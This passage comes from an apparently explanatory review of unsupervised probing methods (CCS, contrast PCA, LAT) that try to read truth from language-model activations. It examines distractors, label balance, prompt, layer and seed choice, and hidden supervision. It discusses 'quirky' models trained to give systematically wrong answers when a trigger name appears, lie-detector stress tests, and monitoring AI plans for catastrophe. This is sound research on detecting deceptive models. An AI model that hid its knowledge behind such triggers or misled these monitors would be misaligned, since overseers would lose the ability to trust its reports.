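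Zou and colleagues compared LAT directions from three sources of text on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The sources were fifty examples from a science exam dataset, five question-and-answer examples that a chat model wrote with "varying degrees of truthfulness", and six sample questions with true answers and machine-written false ones. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy was 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%, respectively. Zou and colleagues take the similar results as evidence that the models have one consistent concept of truthfulness. That inference is fair up to a point, but the researchers chose all three sources because their answers vary in truthfulness. The false answers in the third source came from asking a model for a false answer to each question, so the researchers knew which answers were false even though the fitting step ignored that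 information.

### How much of the work the pairs do

Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons (2023) with the argument that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, not from its special loss. The main evidence is in the original results, where contrast PCA reached 70.1% accuracy and CCS reached 71.2% with the same pairs. The simpler method keeps more than 98% of the accuracy, but guessing would get about half the questions right. Measured as a gain over 50%, contrast PCA keeps about 95% (20.1 of 21.2 points).

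One might conclude that consistency is irrelevant, but that doesn't follow. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write out what contrast PCA maximises. The scores s⁺ and s⁻ of the two halves of a pair both average zero over the dataset after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

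The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while a pair with scores of 2 and 2 contributes nothing. Contrast PCA therefore includes a form of consistency without a separate term for it, because it subtracts one half of each pair from the other.

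Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and contrast PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, contrast PCA and k-means (which sorts the differences into two clusters) did as well as CCS at the layer the researchers used, and varied less from run to run.

All of these comparisons keep the pairs and change the algorithm, so they show that the choice of algorithm hardly matters given the pairs. Testing whether the pairs are necessary would require keeping the algorithm and removing the pairs. The success of LAT suggests that they might not be necessary. LAT for concepts pairs its texts at random, yet Zou and colleagues report that it beat CCS by a wide margin on the DeBERTa model. But LAT's template includes a question that names the concept. It seems likely that something in the input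 has to make truth vary strongly, and that either a pair or a question can do this.

### Putting something else in the texts

If these methods find whatever is prominent in the texts, adding an irrelevant but prominent feature should change what they find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard prompt with a modified one, training each method from 50 random seeds. They used Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions.

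In the crudest test, half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the others with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Contrast PCA and k-means were now good at telling "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and so were many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points. Some of the CCS probes did this with 100% accuracy. A probe fitted with labels could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, so that information was still present.

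It is a little puzzling that this works at all. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so subtraction should remove it. Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that the model may represent combinations of features. Let f be the usual difference between a "positive" and a "negative" ending. Suppose the model represents "positive, then Banana" in its own way, so that the difference is f + b in the Banana pairs and f + s in the Shed pairs. The average difference is f + (b + s)/2. Normalisation subtracts this average and leaves

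Banana pairs: (b − s)/2

Shed pairs: −(b − s)/2

The pairs now fall into two groups on opposite sides of zero. CCS and contrast PCA look for this pattern. If b and s differ enough, it is stronger than the pattern due to truth.

The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick a short text's topic, Chinchilla's top principal component still tracked the right answer and the second tracked the random word, so contrast PCA did well. The random word had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL on all datasets.

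Alice's stated opinion of the film reviews, described earlier, is a more natural distraction. A single mention of it was enough to make the probes track her opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B, and on Chinchilla this happened at every layer tested. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that their results fit two explanations equally well. The probes may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. But the prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probes may only detect whether the same word occurs twice.

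They then tried an opinion that doesn't appear in the final question. The prompt shows Alice sorting texts by topic, explains that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies, and then presents a new text. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did relatively well on all other topics. Contrast PCA and k-means mostly classified the company texts correctly. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout.

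Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes gave Alice's answer consistently, and contrast PCA was 100% accurate on company texts. The same prompt did mislead the model when it answered directly, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. This supports the use of unsupervised probes, since they found the right answers in the activations where the model's outputs gave Alice's. Laurito and colleagues think model size probably explains the difference between the studies, and that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't represent Alice's implied opinion clearly enough for it to stand out. If so, stronger models could be easier to distract this way, because they keep better track of what a character would say.

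### Choosing the wording

Anyone who builds a dataset for these methods has to choose how to word the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues compared three wordings on TruthfulQA. The default gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" wording first added instructions to interpret each question literally and not fall prey to common myths. The "professor" wording attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. They copied the instructions from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid suspicion that they had designed them to cause trouble. On Chinchilla, accuracy was noticeably lower with the default than with either alternative, especially for contrast PCA and k-means. The other models showed less systematic differences.

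Laurito and colleagues found that TruthfulQA had too many ambiguous questions to support a conclusion, so they repeated the test on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. On Mistral-7B, contrast PCA reached 66% accuracy with the default wording and 79% with the other two. A probe trained with labels reached 81% with all three, so the wording changed only how prominent the information was, not how easily a labelled probe could read it.

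Only a researcher who has the correct answers can tell which of these wordings is best, and they may be tempted to choose accordingly. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results, which average over eight to thirteen prompts for each dataset. But when they tested how little data CCS needs, they trained on a single prompt for each model and dataset, the one on which the model's direct answers were most accurate. Although they state this openly, the choice needs labels, and it affects the single-pair result they offer as evidence that truth is salient.

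The choice probably doesn't explain much of that result. They tested the probes on all the prompts, and a choice among nine carries only about three bits of information. The standard deviation of CCS accuracy between prompts was 3.2 points in the main experiment, and the best of nine draws is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Even if they had picked the best CCS prompt every time, the gain would be around five points. This is a rough figure, since probes trained on one pair presumably vary more. The prompt that gets the best direct answers also isn't necessarily the best one for probes. In Laurito and colleagues' test of the three wordings, Mistral-7B's direct answers were most accurate with the default, at 72%, and least accurate with the professor, at 65%, but contrast PCA did better with the professor than with the default.

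Still, someone who wants to claim that a method needs no labels can avoid the question altogether by choosing the prompt at random.

### Why half the answers should be "Yes"

Burns and colleagues also balanced their datasets so that each of the two possible answers was correct half the time, and Farquhar and colleagues did the same. This is normal when building a benchmark, but it requires knowing the answers. The normalisation step also depends on this balance more than one might expect.

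To see why, suppose that a true text scores 1 along the truth direction and a false text scores −1. Let q be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The "Yes" texts then average q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and the "No" texts average 1 − 2q. Normalisation subtracts these averages, so unless q is one half, it removes some of the truth along with the effect of the words "Yes" and "No". The difference between the two halves of a pair becomes

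4(1 − q) if the correct answer is "Yes"

−4q if the correct answer is "No"

and the variance of these differences is 16q(1 − q).

With a balanced dataset, the variance is 4. With 90% "Yes", it is 1.44, and with 99%, it is only 0.16, or 4% of the balanced figure. At 100% it is zero, so an unsupervised method has nothing to find along the truth direction. A method that looks for high variance therefore tends to find something else as the imbalance grows. Imbalance also makes predictions fragile, even if the method finds the right direction. With 99% "Yes", the questions whose answer is "Yes" have a difference of 0.04, barely above the cut-off at zero, so a small disturbance can reverse the prediction.

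Many real-world questions have unbalanced answers. For example, someone who checks whether each of an AI system's plans would cause a catastrophe hopes that nearly all the answers are "No".

Balanced data also helped the model's direct answers. Calibration makes the model choose each option half the time, which is appropriate only if each option is correct about half the time. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, calibration raised the average accuracy of direct answers from 62.8% to 67.2%. The balance therefore doesn't give CCS an unfair advantage over direct answers, but the results for CCS and calibrated direct answers both assume that the data are balanced, which a researcher without answers would not know.

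Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of label balance using Llama 3.1 8B and machine-written solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set. CCS and contrast PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the training solutions were incorrect, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

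They call the second finding surprising, and it is surprising given the arithmetic above, because the variance is zero in both cases. The explanation may be that the arithmetic assumes all false texts are equally false to the model. Incorrect solutions might range from subtle slips to obvious nonsense, and would then still vary along the truth direction after normalisation, while correct solutions resemble one another more. Whatever the reason, a researcher could not have relied on this result in advance.

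In their other test, which is closer to a real use, a model has to recognise malicious sequences of ten computer commands after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences are safe. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, and on no commands, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller model. The unsupervised methods did not do well with balanced data either, so imbalance was only part of the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the balanced-data result to other salient features, such as the length of the answer, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work.

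Researchers can balance the answers without knowing any of them by tossing a coin for each question and, on heads, asking the opposite question, such as "Is it false that cats are mammals?" The expected share of "Yes" answers is then q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half whatever the original share q was. But about half the questions now contain a negation, which is a prominent feature. In Vicidomini's experiment with negated sentences, negation displaced truth as the dominant direction. Comparisons are easier to balance. If exactly one of two candidate answers is right, putting them in random order balances the labels without this drawback, though somebody has to know that exactly one is right.

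### Distractions that occur in practice

Canavan and colleagues looked for more realistic distractions than those of Farquhar and colleagues, which were arguably artificial. For each GSM8K problem, they showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and putting one solution into a different tense changed most by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

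They also used datasets in which two features occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, but nearly all of them still did when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components instead of using only the top one. With online comments, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's predictions matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

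This result is harder to dismiss than the banana result, because the researchers didn't plant a feature and the prompt named the right one. It also limits how much one can expect from a LAT-style template, since naming a concept evidently doesn't guarantee it will be the most prominent feature in the activations.

A last test mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues drew equally from both groups and calculated what share of the total variance in scores came from within the mathematics group:

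relative confidence = ½Var(mathematics) / Var(mixture)

The result is 50% if the scores in the two groups have identical distributions, and approaches 100% if all the political claims get the same middling score. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Some of the purely unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. One prompting-based method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

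The researchers acknowledge that nobody would mix school mathematics with gun policy in practice, and that the large difference between them probably made it easier for some methods to sort examples by origin. But the underlying problem is realistic, because CCS and contrast PCA assume that each question has an answer and that the model has a view on it. To remove questions that don't meet these assumptions, someone has to judge each question, which on difficult subjects can take as much expertise as answering it.

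### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no labels. If "Banana" and "Shed" pairs have different average differences, subtracting each group's own average removes the leftover term (b − s)/2. The hard part is identifying the groups without knowing about the words and without accidentally separating true answers from false ones.

Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. One half of the pair is true and the other false, so truth should roughly cancel out of the average, while "Banana" remains because it occurs in both halves. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the averages. The method normalises the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each cluster, then runs CCS or contrast PCA on the normalised activations. The table gives percentage accuracy on Mistral-7B.

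| Texts | Probe fitted with labels | CCS | CCS with clustering | Contrast PCA | Contrast PCA with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random words | 94 | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Film reviews, Alice's opinion | 85 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| CommonClaim, default wording | 81 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| CommonClaim, literal wording | 81 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 |
| CommonClaim, professor wording | 81 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 |

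Clustering largely removes the harmful effect of random words. It also helps CCS with Alice's opinion, but it barely helps contrast PCA there, and it made the probes worse on one small model, Phi-2. It doesn't change the effect of wording, as Laurito and colleagues expected, because every prompt in a given run has the same wording and so there are no groups to separate. They state that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from the answers it would give in the role of Professor Smith.

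Canavan and colleagues applied the remedy to a harder case, the GSM8K problems with the professor's opinion, and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or contrast PCA. The format of the distraction may be the reason. In the Alice experiment, every prompt contains one of two fixed sentences, which produces two clear clusters. The professor gives a different number for every problem, and the relevant difference is whether that number agrees with the first solution or the second. Averages of activations might not cluster by that difference.

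Even where clustering works, the evidence for this comes from comparing the results with known answers. On a question nobody can answer, a researcher could see that the clusters exist and that normalising each cluster separately changed the probe's answers, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Is this just experimental design?

Defenders can reply that experiments normally work this way. Zou and colleagues model LAT on brain imaging and call its first step "Designing Stimulus and Task". A neuroscientist who wants to know which part of the brain responds to faces shows people faces and houses. She has to know what a face is to do this, and nobody thinks her knowledge invalidates the scan. By the same reasoning, someone looking for truth in a language model has to show it texts that differ in truth.

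The reply is a good defence of the no-labels claim. Writing contrast pairs requires knowing that a question has two opposite answers, and writing a template requires a word for the concept. Neither requires knowing which answer is correct, so both would still be possible for questions humans can't answer. Balancing the answers and picking a prompt by its accuracy do require knowing the correct answers, so a study that does either hasn't shown that its whole procedure works without labels. Those steps can be replaced, but it has yet to be shown that accuracy holds up when they are, and the results on unbalanced sets give some reason to doubt it.

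It helps much less with the prominence claim. If a researcher designs the texts to make truth stand out, its prominence is partly a result of the design. The neuroscientist would conclude only that this region responds more to faces than to houses, not that faces are the most important thing in the brain. Similarly, the conclusion here is that truth is prominent among the differences within these pairs, with this wording and this model. That is still worth knowing, because no choice of texts can bring out a distinction that the model doesn't make. But it is much weaker than the claim that truth is salient in language models generally, and the LIAR results show how easily another feature can be more prominent than truth.

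The comparison with neuroscience raises the standard of evidence for the claim about meaning. Neuroscientists are expected to run controls, such as showing scrambled faces to rule out a response to brightness alone. Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as similar checks for future methods, while allowing that contrast pairs may remain useful for interpretability. Zou and colleagues also accept that reading a direction from activations shows only a correlation. For stronger claims, they call for experiments that strengthen, suppress, remove or restore the direction and then measure the model's behavior.

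## Choosing the layer and token position

After choosing the texts, a researcher has to decide which activations to read. A model with 40 layers computes 4,000 activations for a text of 100 tokens, one per layer at each token. CCS and contrast PCA normally use only one of them, and this choice can determine whether they find truth, something else or nothing.

### Why results differ between layers and tokens

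Each layer changes the previous layer's activation, so what a probe can read depends on the layer. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) fitted linear models at every layer to predict numerical facts such as atomic numbers, and the predictions were already good at intermediate layers. The paper also checked which next tokens were most probable at each layer. It concluded that intermediate layers hold a fact before the model begins to put it into words.

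The choice of layer matters most when a model has the information to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on labelled prompts containing Alice's name and tested them on prompts containing Bob's. Early layers gave little signal. Probes at middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but those at later layers sometimes gave Bob's wrong one.

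The token matters because, in most current language models, an activation can reflect only the text up to that token. An activation halfway through a question can't reflect whether the answer at the end is true. The best layer also depends on the token. Zou and colleagues compared positions on a task about how pleasant various situations are. The word "happiness" in their template gave high accuracy at middle layers, and the last token did so at middle and later layers. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, moving from the full stop to the token with the answer was enough to make the top component track truth.

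### How researchers choose

A researcher can fix the layer in advance, pick the one with the lowest unsupervised loss, pick the one that does best on labelled validation examples, or report whichever does best on the test.

Burns and colleagues mostly fixed the layer and token position in advance. They used the last token at the last layer "for simplicity", although they found that CCS did better at middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. A search over layers therefore didn't inflate their main results, and CCS may even be able to do better than those results show.

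They did use the loss to make one choice. Some of their models have two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the output. For these they used whichever stack generally gave CCS a lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. On ordinary prompts, UnifiedQA's decoder gave 81.0% accuracy, about one point less than its encoder. When wrongly answered questions came before the prompt, the decoder's accuracy fell to 73.5%, while the encoder's held up. So the robustness of CCS in that experiment depended on a choice that needed no labels. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a good layer, because a probe that tracks a character's opinion can have as low a loss as one that tracks the truth.

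Researchers more often choose the layer using labelled validation data. To study how models represent probability and risk, Zou and colleagues extracted a LAT direction from 50 pairs of events without using labels. They then selected the layer using 25 further pairs with known answers, so the method as a whole used labels. For all their linear probes, Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS performed best on the unmodified GSM8K problems.

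Mallen and colleagues proposed a more elaborate rule, the earliest informative layer. For each layer l, they measure the probe's AUROC on validation questions of the same kind as its training questions. A layer counts as informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

and the rule picks the earliest such layer. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88, so a layer at 0.89 wins over a later one at 0.90. If no layer qualifies, they use the middle one.

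The rule needs labels to compute the AUROC, and labels also influenced its design. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the AUROC can't distinguish a layer that represents one from a layer that represents the other. The preference for early layers is meant to make that distinction. Mallen and colleagues adopted it because middle layers had generalised better than later ones, both in earlier work and in their own tests on Bob's prompts. Users of the rule now need labels only for easy cases, but its design relied partly on labels for difficult ones.

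Recent studies of labelled probes use labels to choose the layer, and sometimes the token position. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC, using only training data. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) keeps the layer with the highest validation accuracy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shortlists five layers by AUROC, then uses the same measure to choose between the last token, all tokens and their average. These probes are already trained on labels, but the same procedure would add hidden supervision to CCS, which is trained without them.

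Choosing the layer with the best test accuracy is the least defensible option. Zou and colleagues did this in a small experiment with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They looked for directions that separate a cartoon character's emotions from a neutral expression, tested them on 128 images, and reported accuracy for the best of 12 layers. It ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness. If half the images showed the emotion and the 12 layers' predictions were independent random guesses, the best layer would average about 57% and would reach 60.9% about one time in ten. The result for disgust is weak evidence, but picking the best of 12 layers can't explain the result for happiness.

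### The best of forty layers of noise

Suppose a researcher has 25 yes/no questions with known answers, and a label-free method that produces one direction at each of 40 layers. Suppose also that none of the directions has anything to do with the answers, so that every layer is tossing a coin for each question, independently of the others. A given layer gets 18 or more right with probability 0.0216. The probability that at least one of the 40 does so is

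1 − (1 − 0.0216)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.58

The most likely top score is 18 out of 25, or 72%. On new questions, the layer with the top score still performs at chance, which is 50%.

With n questions, the best of 40 such layers exceeds 50% by roughly 108/√n percentage points. That is about 22 points for 25 questions, 11 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Searching over token positions as well increases this excess. Three positions at each layer give 120 candidates, and the best of them averages about 75% on 25 questions.

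Real layers aren't independent, because each passes on much of the activation it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to get the same questions right. If the 40 layers fell into eight blocks of five, with identical answers within each block, the search would amount to eight tries and the top score would average 64%. If all 40 layers always agreed, it would average 50%, because every layer would have the same score. To find where a real model falls in this range, a researcher can shuffle the known answers, repeat the whole search, and record the best score. Doing this a thousand times shows how high a score the search tends to produce by luck, given how similar the model's layers are.

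Testing the best-scoring layer on new questions removes the inflation in its score, but the choice of layer still depends on labels. Choosing one of 40 layers takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. That is far too little to supply the answers to hundreds of new questions, but it can be enough to determine which of several features the researcher reports.

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

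Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans, which record activity at about 100,000 small locations called voxels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. A common cause is "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

They demonstrated this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels whose responses differed between conditions. They split the data only afterward, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced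 the scans with random numbers.

With voxels selected using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, so the object finding was real but exaggerated. Splitting the data into training and test sets had not prevented the inflated accuracy, because the voxels had originally been selected using both sets. Someone who picks a layer using a whole dataset and then splits that dataset to train and test a probe makes the same mistake.

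The danger is smaller with layers because a layer search selects one candidate from a few dozen, whereas the neuroscientists could combine many voxels, each selected for its chance agreement with the conditions. Random numbers could therefore reach 90% in their experiment, but only about 72% in the example with 40 layers, and much less with more questions.

Selection can also distort a comparison when the effect is real. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D. The selected region appeared to respond more to A than to B, and the difference was significant in 20 of 100 runs, whereas a sound test would find one in about five. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer at which CCS did best, which may similarly favour CCS over the other probes. Ranking those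 methods wasn't their main purpose, and the large effects they report probably don't depend on it.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since many of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. They recommend selecting with independent data, or avoiding selection by reporting every location and correcting for the number of tests.

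### Claims about where a model represents something

Researchers also use layer curves to locate something in a model. *MechELK* (2026), which presents a framework for eliciting latent knowledge, reports that knowledge is mostly encoded in layers 12 to 20 of 32, with a peak at layer 16. A claim about location needs more support than one about accuracy, particularly if the evidence is agreement with human answers.

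Suppose the people who supply the answers are right about 90% of the questions. A direction at layer 14 tracks the truth perfectly and matches their answers 90% of the time. A direction at layer 25 tracks what people believe and matches their answers 100% of the time. A researcher who picks the layer where her method best matches the human answers will pick layer 25 and mistakenly report that the model represents truth there. Testing on new questions won't reveal the mistake if the same people answer them, because layer 25 will match best again.

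Even with perfect labels, the layer where a probe performs best depends on the texts and the property. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for social bias in text. In its more difficult setting, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. The paper's explanation is that particular words in the texts revealed the bias, and information about individual words is strongest in early layers. The best layer therefore shows where a probe can most easily read those words, which may not be where the model uses them to form a biased judgment.

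Searching over layers can also create the appearance of a peak. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested neural networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer by its test score, rather than on validation data, raised the reported peak by an average of 0.034 and by as much as 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared the peak layer with the network's output layer. If the output layer is among the candidates, a peak layer chosen by test score always scores at least as high. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing on validation data instead reversed the result. Some of these differences may reflect real differences between the people in the validation and test sets, but a peak that depends on which people are tested would still be a poor basis for saying where a network holds its information.

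### Do wide plateaus make the choice harmless?

Defenders can reply that layer curves are often flat over a wide range. If layers 12 to 20 all give nearly the same accuracy, picking the best of them hardly inflates the score. Some published curves support this. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers of each model and compared the best layer's score with that of a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In the easier setting of *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth.

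But in the harder setting of the same paper, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 points higher. For LAT on TruthfulQA, the best layer outperformed the one chosen on a few labelled examples by 0.2 to 10.0 percentage points.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a more extreme case with Llama 3.3 70B. For two of its probes, the usual validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where most scores were close to chance. The paper therefore used a different procedure, based on role-play, to choose layers 22 and 36 for its main results. Moving one probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its score on one test from 0.645 to 0.862 but lowered it on another from 0.520 to 0.170 (0.5 is chance). No single layer was best for both tests, and the paper also reports the early-layer results so readers can see how much the change of layer affected the scores.

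A more serious problem is that a plateau on one kind of question may not extend to another. UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder were about one point apart on ordinary prompts but ten points apart on misleading ones, so the choice could reasonably have seemed harmless from the ordinary results alone. Mallen and colleagues found, however, that across all their models and layers, the AUROC of CCS and contrast PCA on Alice's easy questions predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. This was much less true of labelled probes. So for these two methods, a layer that works on questions people can check may well work on questions they can't. But this evidence comes from models that researchers had trained to make simple, known errors, and UnifiedQA's decoder is a counterexample.

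A plateau also weakens any claim about location. If nine layers do equally well, the score hardly depends on which one the researcher picks, but she also can't say that the model represents truth at layer 16 and not at layer 13. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model family tested, which suggests that some peaks are more than noise. But a chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so the two results are not fully independent.

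Researchers can keep the no-labels claim by fixing the layer before seeing any answers, for example at half the model's depth, and showing the results at all the other layers alongside. EleutherAI, a research group, tested VINC-S, its extension of contrast PCA, at the earliest informative layer. The methods hardly differed there, so the group also averaged over all layers. On that average, the best versions of VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.611 for contrast PCA and 0.63 for the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. An average over all layers can't benefit from a lucky choice of layer, but it includes layers that nobody would use, so it understates what each method can do at a good one.

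## Tuning settings and picking among runs

After fixing the texts, layer and token position, a researcher still has to choose settings for the method. Training a CCS probe requires a learning rate (how far each training step moves the probe), a stopping point, and a random starting position, which depends on a number called the seed. A loss with several terms requires a weight for each. An SAE requires a width and a level of sparsity. Papers often list these settings in an appendix. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the best accuracy has used the answers to choose it, even though the setting itself contains no answer.

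### Keeping one run out of several

The seed can matter a great deal, though it looks like the most harmless of these settings. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 seeds on each of their datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the worst, median and best runs on four of those datasets, alongside that of one version of their eigenvector method, which has no seed. In SNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

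| Dataset and token | Worst run | Median run | Best run | Eigenvector method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| RTE, full stop | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 |

It makes no difference which run a researcher reports on the Amazon reviews, but on RTE the best run scores 11 points higher than the typical one. That run may really be better than the others or just lucky on the test questions, but either way, nobody could have identified it without the answers.

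Burns and colleagues avoided this by keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which doesn't require known answers. The rule might still pick a poor run. Roger found that the loss on new questions didn't predict accuracy well, and Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, using the yes/no questions in BoolQ. CCS probes on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs but were right only 52% of the time, while probes on its decoder were much less confident and right 98% of the time. Confidence, which the CCS loss rewards, can therefore be higher where accuracy is lower. This example compares two parts of a model, not two runs on the same part, so it doesn't show that the lowest-loss rule fails.

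Still, a bad label-free rule can only cost accuracy. It can't bring the answers into the result, so the no-labels claim survives it.

### Setting one weight with labels

Fry and colleagues also designed a new loss, which shows how much a single setting can do. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along a direction of length 1. Let D be the average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² over all pairs and M the average of (s⁺ + s⁻)². The midpoint-displacement loss is

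loss = λM − (1 − λ)D

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Minimising it favours directions along which the two texts are far apart (large D) and their midpoint stays near zero (small M).

Several methods are special cases of this loss. At λ = 0 the loss is −D, so minimising it is the same as contrast PCA. At λ = ½ the loss is (M − D)/2, or twice the average of s⁺s⁻, so it gives the same direction as the version of Schouten and Bloem's method that uses those products. Close to λ = 1, it behaves much like CCS.

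The weight λ can change which direction the method picks. Suppose pairs score 2 and −1 (or −2 and 1) along one direction, and 0.5 and −0.5 (or the reverse) along another. The first has D = 9 and M = 1, and the second has D = 1 and M = 0. With λ = 0, the losses are −9 and −1, so the method picks the first direction. With λ = 0.9, they are 0 and −0.1, so it picks the second. The loss provides no basis for choosing between these values of λ.

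Fry and colleagues chose λ in two ways. The first was to look for the value whose probes pointed most nearly in the same direction as CCS probes, which requires no labels. The second was a grid search for accuracy. They trained three probes with each of eleven values, kept the value with the highest accuracy on 600 labelled training examples, and then tried eleven more values around it. For the final result, they trained ten probes with the chosen λ and kept the one with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues had. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 400 other examples, averaged over five datasets.

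| Model | CCS | Contrast PCA | New loss, λ matched to CCS | New loss, λ set with labels | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

With λ set by labels, the new loss beats CCS by 4.5 points. With λ matched to CCS, it beats CCS by less than one point, so most of the gain depends on the labels. Using the better of CCS and contrast PCA in each of the table's four rows would give an average of 75.1%, almost the same as the tuned loss. The labels therefore seem to have served mainly to choose between two existing label-free methods. On several datasets, the search selected λ = 0, which is contrast PCA. Choosing the better method in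 each row takes only four yes/no decisions, a tiny amount of information, but nobody would have known how to make them without the labels.

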